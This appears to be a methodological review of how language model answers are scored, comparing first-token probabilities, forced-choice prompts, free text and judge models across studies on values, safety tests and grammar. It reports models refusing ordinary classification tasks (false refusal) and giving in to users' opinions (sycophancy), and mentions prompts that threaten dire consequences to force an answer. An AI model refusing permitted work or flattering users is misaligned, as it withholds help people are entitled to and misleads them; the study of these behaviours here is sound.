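So the text answers were more stable than the first-token answers where the two often disagreed, but not where they mostly agreed. Mistral 7B's text answers were even slightly less stable than its first-token answers when the questions contained typing errors or swapped words. The researchers attributed this to replies in which the model refused or wrote that no option was correct. First-token scoring can't record either kind of reply, so its answers have fewer ways to vary.

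Some of the disagreement arose because the option letter was not the first token of the reply. Llama 2 always started with a space token, and Gemma usually started with "Answer:". The researchers tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, which made the probability-based answers a little steadier, but the text answers were still steadier. They also tried PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for particular option letters and removes it from the probabilities. For Gemma and the small Llama 2, whose text and probability-based answers disagreed more than half the time, the text answers still showed less bias towards particular letters than the corrected probabilities.

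Both studies used small or medium-sized models that are now several generations old. In their results the disagreement shrank as models got better at following the instruction to give a letter, so the figure of 66.2 percent shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models. But even if a model follows that instruction perfectly, so that its first token matches its text, the researcher still won't know whether it would have refused without the instruction.

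### Scoring whole answers instead of first tokens

*My Answer is C* tested only first-token probabilities. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for similar tests of methods that score the whole text of each candidate answer. Two other studies include such methods.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared five methods on questions about what a speaker means, covering irony, metaphor, humour and four other phenomena, with 20 to 40 items for each. The methods were free generation, string scoring, label scoring, having the model rate each option on a five-point scale, and measuring how similar each option was to the prompt in the model's internal representation. They classified the free replies by hand. They tested two GPT-3.5-era models from OpenAI, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and FLAN-T5-XL.

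No method was best throughout. Label scoring gave the highest accuracy for three models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free generation was slightly better, and even string scoring beat label scoring. With text-davinci-002, each of the three methods was best on some phenomena. The choice of method seemed to matter most for the weaker models. Tsvilodub and colleagues worry that these differences could let researchers choose, even unintentionally, the method that gives the result they hoped for, and they suggest deciding on the analysis in advance.

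Scoring the whole string therefore doesn't always fix the problems with first-token scoring. There is less evidence on refusals, because questions about irony contain nothing that would trigger one.

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) took questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and compared three ways of reading a model's answer: from the first token, from whole answers such as "A. Strongly agree", and from generated text. They scored whole answers by the inverse of perplexity, which is the length-normalised average from the previous section converted back into a probability. They then changed the style of the prompt, reversed the order of the labels, and replaced the letters with numbers. These changes don't alter the meaning of the question, but the answers shifted substantially under all three methods.

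They also tested whether the survey answers predict how models rate actions in everyday scenarios. For each survey question, they had GPT-4-turbo write scenarios with opposing actions, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them an assisted living facility. They then asked the tested models to rate each action. The values measured by the survey questions correlated only weakly with these ratings. For a researcher who wants to know what a model will do, this weak correlation is more worrying than the instability, because even a perfectly stable score could fail to predict behaviour.

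The study provides little evidence about refusals, however. If a generated reply contains no valid option, Shen and colleagues divide its count equally among all the options, so a model that refuses a question every time gets the same score as one that picks options at random. One of their prompt styles also starts the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", which leaves little opportunity to refuse. These choices are sensible in a study of values, but nobody can recover a refusal rate from the scores. A direct test of whole-string scoring against written refusals, of the kind Wang and colleagues asked for, would need to keep refusals as a separate category.

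### Stronger demands for an answer

An instruction such as "only answer with the label" doesn't change the options but makes it harder for a model to avoid choosing one. In some models it changes the refusal rate a lot, though it does not always lower it.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied over-refusal, which they call false refusal. They gave 16 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three classification tasks: judging whether a text is offensive, judging whether it is polite, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most prompts asked how a particular kind of person would classify the text, such as a Muslim person or a transgender woman. The nine prompt templates combined three phrasings with three levels of strictness. The unforced version only asked the question. The semi-forced version added "Only answer with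 the label." The forced version also told the model it had to pick one of the options.

The researchers report that models refused more when the prompt did not force an answer, most clearly on the offensiveness task. They give the unforced refusal rates for five models, along with each model's average over all three levels. Since each level covered about a third of the prompts, the average for the two stricter levels can be worked out from these figures:

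| Model | Refusals, unforced | Refusals, two stricter levels (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | under 1% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 52% | under 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | about 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | about 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | about 94% |

A short instruction removed most or nearly all of the first three models' refusals. A researcher who used only the stricter prompts would conclude that Gemma 2 9B hardly ever refuses this task. The published averages imply that the two Llama 2 models refused more often when the prompt demanded a label, even though the paper lists both as examples of the downward trend. Their refusals show no clear fall on the task of comparing two sentences either. Llama 2 7B refused 8.6 percent of the unforced prompts for that task, 7.8 percent of the semi-forced ones and 10.4 percent of the forced ones.

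The scoring may be partly responsible for the rise in refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues detected refusals by the opening words of the reply, including "no," and "no." along with "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". Some of their prompts ask whether a certain person would classify a text as offensive or not offensive. A model told to be brief might well answer "No." to mean that the text is not offensive, and the scorer would count this as a refusal. A long unforced reply could also open politely and refuse in its second sentence, which the scorer would miss. Both errors would make strict prompts look worse than they are. The researchers did not have people check the labels, so it is unclear how much of the rise is real.

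A regression on all the results separates the effect of strictness from that of phrasing. When the prompt included "Only answer with the label", the odds of refusal were about a seventh to a quarter of those for the first unforced prompt, depending on the phrasing. Telling the model that it had to pick an option made almost no further difference. A small change of phrasing could matter as much as an explicit demand, since one of the other unforced prompts, which only rephrased the question, had odds about a fifth as high as the first. The prompt had less influence than the choice of model, the task or the persona.

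More pressure to pick an option can also backfire. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the answers but did not insist on one, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, while the most compliant model, Mistral 7B v0.1, gave valid answers 75.8 percent of the time. The researchers then strengthened the demand in four steps, ending with the threat that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

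Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a valid answer every time under all four demands. GPT-3.5 did so at least 80.6 percent of the time, while the two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers under any of them. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A researcher can therefore get almost any rate of valid answers from some models by changing one sentence of the prompt. Of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues found using this questionnaire on language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice, and some did not publish the exact wording.

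### Taking the options away

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the list of answer options. They asked Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5 to write a blog post, an opinion piece or similar text about each proposition, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 200 texts that people had also labelled, GPT-4 was right at least 99 percent of the time for both models.

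GPT-3.5's majority answer differed between the two formats on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's on 23. In every case, the model mostly agreed with the proposition when it picked from the list and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely.

These models also contradicted themselves within a single format. Across ten slightly different phrasings of the multiple-choice prompt, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. In free text, they did so on 10 and 13, respectively. This instability alone doesn't explain the changes between formats, because random changes should go in both directions and all 42 went the same way. The format, or something that came with it, must have had an effect of its own. The free-text prompts also asked the model to take a clear stance, so the experiment shows answers changing from yes to no but gives less evidence of how often a model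 would decline to answer.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews earlier work and describes the direction of the effect of answer format as disputed. It cites one study in which models' cultural alignment effects became stronger without the fixed options, and another in which the answers were fairly consistent across the two formats. It is therefore unlikely that a single correction factor could convert multiple-choice results into free-text results.

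A researcher can also keep the list and add options for not choosing. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models compared pairs of values and could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking one. When the prompt asked directly for the model's preference, these neutral answers made up 48.2 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the model. With only two options, the models would have had to pick a value in all of those cases. The researchers excluded the neutral answers from their later analysis because they needed a ranking without ties, but in a study of refusals or abstentions those answers would be the result.

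### Multiple-choice and open-ended safety tests

The most recent paired comparison uses larger models and questions from established safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 220 items in two forms, one with the options printed and one without. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered each form of every item twice, once directly and once through a program that asked it the full question three times and combined the answers, which gave 4,400 replies in total.

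Both forms were scored from the model's written reply, not from answer probabilities. In the multiple-choice form, a program extracted the chosen letter and compared it with the answer key. In the open-ended form, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the reply with instructions written for each test. Gringras states that the two forms therefore differ in scoring as well as format.

| Test | What it measures | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
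|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not giving in to the user's opinion | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | Facts about AI models | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

None of these five is a refusal test. The wider study includes one, a mixture of prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench (another collection for detecting over-refusal), but it has no multiple-choice version and is not among the 220 pairs. Gringras sums up the differences as about 5 to 20 points of measured safety. That range describes bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, not the effect of format on refusal rates.

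In the sycophancy test, the form of the question changed which model came first. With the options printed, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57.1 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 42.1 percent of the time. In the open-ended form, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and Opus 75.0 percent. The change to open-ended questions raised Opus's score by 32.9 points and Mistral Large 2's by 31.4, but GPT-5.2's by only 2.9. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different tool.

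It is unclear why the sycophancy scores rose so much. Gringras suggests that a model may be more likely to agree with the user when an agreeing answer is printed as an option, which the open-ended form does not show. Another possibility is that a model can write a balanced answer in free text but cannot select one from the list, in which case the score depends on how the judge is instructed to treat balanced answers. Reply length does not explain the difference, since sycophantic and non-sycophantic open-ended replies had almost the same average length.

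BBQ has more to do with declining to answer. Each item has a passage about two people and a question such as which of them did something wrong. In 32 of the 60 items, the ambiguous ones, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the right response is that one can't tell. The multiple-choice form lists this response as an option, which makes abstaining easy. Models did slightly better without the list, though one would expect them to do worse. A classifier labelled 320 of the 600 open-ended replies as hedging. This equals the number of replies to the ambiguous items, but the saved summary does not record whether they were the same replies.

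Most of the difference on BBQ came from the other 28 items, where the passage contains the answer. Scores on these rose from 91.1 percent to 99.3 percent when the options were removed. In a separate experiment with a larger set of BBQ items and one more model, models that answered directly picked the "unknown" option for 9.4 percent of the questions whose answer was in the passage. Perhaps models sometimes pick "unknown" because it is listed, when they would not have abstained in free text. If so, a list of options can create refusal-like decisions as well as hide them, depending on which options it contains.

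In a small trial, Gringras gave GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ten open-ended BBQ items each and told them to name a person. The judge graded 8 of the 10 GPT-5.2 replies and 4 of the 10 DeepSeek replies as safe, compared with all 20 when the models could write freely. The trial is only weak evidence, because Gringras had picked the items based on earlier multiple-choice results and the judge still counted a well-founded "I can't tell" as safe. The results fit the idea that open-ended scores are high partly because the models can decline to choose.

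Removing the options changes the task, most clearly on MMLU, where all five models scored 7 to 11 points lower without them. Gringras examined 32 replies that were wrong in the open-ended form although the same model had picked the right letter. Some of these replies asked for missing information, and three of the questions referred to the absent options. Without those three questions, the difference for direct answers fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. A reply that asks for the missing options shows only that the question no longer makes sense, even though it looks like an abstention. The remaining difference could arise because recognising an answer is easier than producing it, or because the grader changed.

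*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports a much larger difference for questions about hazardous knowledge, which models often refuse in open-ended form but almost never as multiple choice. Here too, however, the two forms differ in what the model has to disclose to answer.

Having one judge grade both sets of replies would remove the difference in scoring from Gringras's comparison, but the tasks would still differ because the model would see the options in only one form. The paired results show that changing the whole procedure changes scores enough to reorder the models. They can't show how much of that change comes from the options, the model's task or the grader.

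### Different scorers on the same replies

Grading the same replies with two scorers isolates the effect of the scorer. Gringras did this for refusals on the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts. An early version of the study detected refusals with a list of keywords, which he later replaced with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On the same 11,622 replies, the two scorers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than expected by chance.

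The choice of scorer affected the conclusions. Gringras compared five of his exploratory findings under keyword scoring and under the judge, and concluded that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests, keyword scoring gave a change of −14.2 points and the judge +3.6. For the fall in over-refusal when software splits a request into smaller questions, the two methods nearly agreed, at −15.3 and −13.7 points. Both methods scored the same replies to the same prompts, so the differences between their results come entirely from the scoring.

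Two judge models agreed with each other much better, at least in one check. Claude Opus 4.6 graded a sample of the same replies, and its labels matched Gemini's on 94.7 percent of 3,451 usable records, with a kappa of 0.857. Some replies appear more than once in these records, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,451 different replies would.

In the other check, GPT-5.2 graded 200 replies from the main study, 50 from each of four tests. It agreed with the original scores on 90 percent of the 198 usable replies, with an overall kappa of 0.790. Kappa was 0.947 on TruthfulQA, 0.929 on BBQ, 0.776 on sycophancy and 0.493 on the refusal prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. The first three tests are multiple-choice in the main study, so GPT-5.2 only had to match an extracted letter, whereas on the refusal prompts it had to match another judge's interpretation of free text.

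Kappas of 0.857 and 0.493 for the same kind of prompt are hard to reconcile. The lower figure comes from at most 50 replies, and the sample was weighted towards longer ones, which may be harder to classify. The sample is too small to show that GPT-5.2 is a worse judge than Opus, but the result is a reason not to rely on the higher figure alone. Neither check included the open-ended replies from the 220 pairs. Gringras had a language model audit the grading of those replies, and no independent person checked its verdicts. One audit, of 30 BBQ replies, found none that the judge had graded too leniently.

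Even if two judges agreed perfectly, they could both be wrong about a model's refusal rate, because they could share the same mistakes or the same questionable definition of refusal. Human labels are not an undisputed standard either. Röttger and colleagues took 100 of the invalid answers to the Political Compass Test, and two of them labelled each answer as arguing for both sides, arguing for one side, refusing, or none of these. They disagreed about 18 answers, and in ten of those cases only one of them labelled the answer a refusal.

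After discussion with a third author, 6 of the 100 replies were classed as refusals. In 63 the model argued for both sides, which Wen and colleagues would class as a form of abstention, and in 95 it stressed that it could not express an opinion. The share of refusals in this set is therefore 6 percent if only outright refusals count, but could be as high as 95 percent if every reply stressing that the model could not express an opinion counts too.

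## Tests where the right answer is known

When two scoring methods disagree about a model's opinions, a researcher can't look up which one is wrong. But if the questions have agreed answers, the researcher can count each method's errors. The clearest case is a dispute about grammar, where each test item is a sentence and the question is whether it is correct English.

### Asking whether a sentence is correct

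In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 test sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight features of English, including adjective order and centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another ("The cat that the dog chased ran away"). They asked each model about every sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers from each.

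| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The figures for text-davinci-003 imply that it said yes to nearly every sentence, so it was right about roughly 95 percent of the grammatical ones but only one in six of the ungrammatical ones. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences did far better on the ungrammatical ones.

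The models also answered inconsistently. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more common answer. Using only the more common answers did not help, because it raised the share of yes answers from 74.7 to 85.0 percent. The inconsistency is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because the models ran on default settings, and a model that samples its answers and gives "yes" a constant probability of 0.8 will differ from its usual answer about twice in ten tries.

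Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models do not have human-like language abilities. They anticipated the reply that the models had misunderstood the task, and answered that nobody could ever disprove the claim of human-like ability if any test that works for people can be dismissed as unsuitable for models.

### Comparing a good sentence with a bad one

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the two davinci models on the same material without asking them any questions. For each sentence they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair, for example "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

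Accuracy was at or near 100 percent for every feature except centre embedding, where people were right only 47.1 percent of the time. The more probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more often people accepted it, with a correlation of 0.74 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of participants accepted sentences of this type. It also marks "themselves" as wrong when used for one person, a use many speakers find normal. Some of the "errors" in the original data may therefore be differences between speakers.

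Their third point was that the people and the models had received different instructions. People had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply freely. When the models got the same instructions as the people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still performed near chance, so the bias was not their only problem. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than the human participants.

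### The rejoinder

The original team responded in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024). They pointed out that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from theirs, and that the other side had counted a strange reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as correct. Their main objection was that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one. They argued that if probability indicates grammaticality, there should be a cut-off that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified 60 percent of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003, about as many as the models judged correctly when asked.

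Both results can be true because a sentence's log-likelihood also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Suppose "Dogs barks." has a log-likelihood of −20 and a correct thirty-word sentence has −90. Any cut-off that accepts the long sentence will also accept "Dogs barks." The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same length and vocabulary, so most of the difference in their log-likelihoods comes from the grammar.

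Leivada and colleagues also hold that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, so there is nothing to compare. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) replies that even if this is true of individual sentences, the strength of a preference within a pair can vary and can match human judgments.

The pairs show that the davinci models had learned a good deal of grammar that their answers did not reveal. This is not evidence that the models could judge a single sentence as people do, so Dentella and colleagues' result on that narrower question still holds.

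### The sentence and the word "yes"

Much of the dispute comes down to a distinction that Hu and Levy (2023) drew in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A researcher can calculate either of these:

P("Every child has studied.")

P("Yes" | "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English? Every child has studied.")

One measure is the probability that the model writes the sentence. The other is the probability that it writes "Yes" after a question about the sentence. A model could give the sentence a high probability and still answer "No", because its answer also depends on how it handles the question.

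Both methods compared in the grammar tests use probabilities. First-token scoring of "Yes" and "No" is a way of asking the model, even though the model writes nothing, so the grammar results in favour of "probability measurement" do not support using it for yes/no questions.

Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three styles of question, using six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging one sentence, and choosing between two sentences. Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as questioning. The two kinds of score agreed less as the task or question moved further from plain next-word prediction.

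They suggest that the probabilities a model gives to sentences could represent its competence, and that its answers to prompts could represent its performance, by analogy with people who know a rule but slip when tired. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this analogy. More time lets a person recover from a slip, but it doesn't help a model, because the model's weights and the preceding text fix its next-word probabilities. Katzir therefore holds that a model's failures are failures of competence.

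Direct measurement had another advantage when the models judged single sentences. It compared the good sentence with the bad one, while a model that was asked about each sentence had to answer "Yes" for the good one and "No" for the bad one. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a share of 95 percent for the good sentence and 80 percent for the bad one. It answers "Yes" to both and gets one wrong, although it clearly distinguishes them.

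Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, removed this advantage by comparing the share of "Yes" across the pair. They used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs. These are the percentages of pairs that each method got right:

| Model | Sentence probability | Share of "Yes", compared across the pair | Choosing A or B |
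|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6 | 73.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.1 | 88.9 | 81.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.5 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.3 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2 57B | 80.4 | 89.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2 57B Instruct | 79.7 | 86.8 | 82.5 |

Once the bias towards yes was cancelled out, asking the question worked better than using raw sentence probability for five of the six models, and two of them scored slightly above the human score of 88.6 percent. The earlier advice to prefer sentence probabilities therefore came partly from how researchers had scored the answers and partly from the small models they had used.

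### Task demands and small models

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses the idea of task demands, from child psychology, to explain why model size matters. A task demand is any difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a speaking test would miss what they understand. Similarly, a model asked about grammar must interpret the question and produce an answer in the right form.

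They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. In the grammar test, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or directly compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences. Direct comparison generally gave higher accuracy, and its advantage shrank as models grew. The evidence for this shrinkage was weak in the grammar test (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families scored near chance at every size when asked the question. The same pattern was clearer in word prediction. It also appeared during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, where the less demanding test revealed abilities earlier.

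Hu and Frank also compared forced choice with written answers. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. In the forced choice, a model was right if it gave the correct answer a higher average log-probability per token than the intuitive one. Small models rated the correct answer slightly more likely than the intuitive one, but they rated other answers, neither correct nor intuitive, much more likely. Forced choice thus counted them as right for ranking two answers that they would seldom write. It is debatable whether this reveals hidden ability or only creates the appearance of it, and I would not call it knowledge of the solution.

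### Newer models and a less familiar language

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) repeated the comparison in October 2026 on 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The test was about which word in a sentence is stressed. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

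Sentence probabilities beat chance for every model, and for the smaller models they also beat both kinds of question. Asking which of two sentences was better worked best for some larger models, with up to 95.3 percent correct for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Yes/no questions were generally the weakest method, even though Pasternak compared the answers across each pair much as Ide and colleagues had. The good result Ide and colleagues got with yes/no questions may therefore not hold for other material or prompts.

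Pasternak thinks this happens because models seldom write stress marks unprompted, which makes both sentences in a pair improbable for reasons unrelated to meaning. To test this, he replaced the marks with random symbols, as in "$:#swam#:$". Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for sentence probabilities, and the number of cases in which the A-or-B question significantly outperformed them rose from five to twelve. This supports his explanation, though only for one linguistic phenomenon.

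*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, November 2026) shows a different weakness of sentence probabilities. It reports results for 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs. The correct sentence was the more probable one 95.1 percent of the time for subject–verb agreement, but only 15.3 percent of the time for the vocative, the form that standard Ukrainian requires when addressing someone by name. The models gave a higher probability to the equivalent of "Oleh, come in" than to the correct "Olezhe, come in".

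Longer word forms explain part of this, since dividing by the number of tokens raised the score to 32.3 percent. The researchers also tested 46 borrowed expressions that the handbooks reject. The models usually gave the correct alternative the higher probability, but they scored below 50 percent on seven items where the rejected form is common in everyday Ukrainian. A sentence's probability reflects how people write, so the wrong sentence can get the higher probability where common usage differs from the official rule. When asked to choose, one Ukrainian-adapted model picked the correct sentence 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent when scored by sentence probability.

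Asking had its own problem, a bias toward one answer letter. The researchers asked about every pair twice, with the sentences swapped. Ten of the 19 models picked the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 percent of pairs, so they nearly always gave the same letter. No base model picked the same sentence both times in as many as 20 percent of pairs, while four instruction-tuned models did so in more than 60 percent. For three of those four, asking and sentence probability did not differ significantly in accuracy.

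Babarytskyi and colleagues dismiss the scores of models that answer by position, which seems too harsh. One such model, a base model with 12 billion parameters, scored 84.6 percent when asked to choose between two sentences, although it picked the same sentence in both orders only 19 percent of the time. They averaged the margins from the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter, so a model with only that preference should score near 50 percent. The 84.6 percent probably reflects some knowledge of Ukrainian, but a user who asked the question once would mostly get the letter the model tends to pick.

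### Where comparing candidates holds models back

The grammar studies compare the probabilities of whole sentences. In most knowledge tests, the candidates are answers to a question, and there the evidence can favour written replies. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared four ways of answering across 36 instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters:

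- **Log-likelihood:** the most probable candidate counts as the model's answer.
- **Strict:** the model may write only "Final answer:" and its answer.
- **Soft:** the model may reason first, but must end with that line.
- **Free:** the model may answer in any form.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. Log-likelihood scores exist only for the six multiple-choice tests at the top. The next four tests have questions about a passage, and the last five are mathematics tests.

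| Test | Free | Soft | Strict | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.5 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.6 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 21.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.4 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 65.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.0 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 46.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 33.2 |
| GPQA | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 25.9 |
| SQuAD-v2 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 44.7 | – |
| HotpotQA | 82.4 | 71.0 | 66.0 | – |
| DROP | 64.5 | 60.2 | 48.4 | – |
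| CoQA | 86.7 | 76.5 | 71.3 | – |
| GSM8K | 73.6 | 73.6 | 43.1 | – |
| ASDiv | 82.1 | 81.5 | 68.2 | – |
| Math | 57.3 | 60.2 | 49.3 | – |
| AIME25 | 15.7 | 14.4 | 13.2 | – |
| AIME24 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 18.1 | – |

Log-likelihood scoring came last on all six multiple-choice tests. Strict answers beat it by 6 to 28 points even though they leave no room for visible reasoning, so the chance to reason explains little of the gap. Reasoning mattered much more in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent with strict answers to 73.6 percent with soft ones.

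The cause of the log-likelihood gap is less clear. On average, this form of forced choice underestimated what instruction-tuned models could answer, but the averages mix very small models with large ones. The choice of candidate strings and any correction for length can also change log-likelihood scores considerably, so a different version of the method might have done better.

The scores for written answers depend on the method used to read them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also scored the soft answers with a pattern search and compared the results with a judge model's labels, which agreed with people on 97.5 percent of 3,212 checked answers. On multiple choice, the pattern search scored the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 23.8 points too low, which dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. In nearly all of these errors, the search had found an answer but failed to match it to the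 answer key.

### Knowledge and refusals

Sentence probabilities work better for measuring knowledge in base models and small models, if the researcher can write closely matched pairs and the correct forms are also the common ones. Asking the model directly works better with many large instruction-tuned models, especially for unusual text or official rules that people often ignore. If the answer takes several steps to work out, the researcher should let the model write them down.

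These recommendations depend on an answer key, which does not exist for a refusal rate. Test prompts can be labelled by whether a model should decline them, but the labels do not show how often it does. If a model gets a grammar question wrong because the format confused it, the researcher can say that the test hid what the model knew. But a refusal caused by the format is the behaviour the researcher set out to measure, if users meet the same format.

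Comparing probabilities across pairs worked well for grammar but could be seriously misleading here. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.99 after a dangerous request and 0.90 after a harmless one. The pair comparison gives the model a perfect score for distinguishing the two requests, even though it declines both. A general lean towards yes or no, which is a nuisance in a grammar test, may be the main finding in a study of over-refusal.

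Hu and Levy's distinction does apply to refusals. Asking a model "Would you help with this request?" shows how it answers a question about helping, which may differ from what it does when a user makes the request. The counterpart of sentence probability is the total probability of all replies that decline. Researchers can estimate this by sampling replies to the request itself.

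## Experiments that vary the wording of the answer

Researchers can avoid yes/no questions by sampling replies to real requests, but many tests still use them because the answers are easy to count. The count depends partly on how the researcher words the question and the possible answers. Several experiments have systematically varied this wording, using moral dilemmas, factual questions and legal texts. They show that a model can answer "no" for reasons that have little to do with the content of the question.

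### Three influences on one answer

Suppose a researcher asks, "Do you approve of deleting the records? Answer yes or no," and the model answers "no". The model may be against the deletion, but it may also tend to write "no" whatever the question, or to choose the option printed last. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish these explanations, because all three make "no" more likely each time.

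People answering surveys show a similar problem called acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is around 10 percent. One way to detect it is to ask both a question and its opposite. If someone says yes to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", the answers reflect a tendency to say yes more than an opinion.

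Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, calculates two numbers from such a pair of questions. Let p₊ be the share of answers that endorse an act when "yes" means endorsement, as in "Do you approve?", and p₋ the share that endorse it when "no" means endorsement, as in "Do you oppose?". Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The number z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the act) to +1 (always for it). The number b measures the model's bias toward one answer, from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

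In an invented example, a model endorses an act 30 percent of the time when asked if it approves and 90 percent of the time when asked if it opposes. This gives z = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, a slight lean in favour of the act, and b = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong bias towards answering "no". A researcher who asked only the "approve" question would report 70 percent rejection, while one who asked only the "oppose" question would report 90 percent support.

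The share of "yes" answers over both questions is (1 + b) / 2, or 20 percent here. A model with the same stance and no pull would endorse the act 60 percent of the time under either question.

The prompt also prints the two answers in some order. If it always ends with "yes or no", a preference for the last option looks like a preference for "no". The researcher can repeat both questions with "no or yes" and separate the two effects:

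word = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2

position = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2

If b is −0.6 with "yes" first and −0.2 with "no" first, the effect of the word is −0.4 and the effect of the position is −0.2. A negative position effect means that the model is biased towards the option printed last.

### Word and position in ten models

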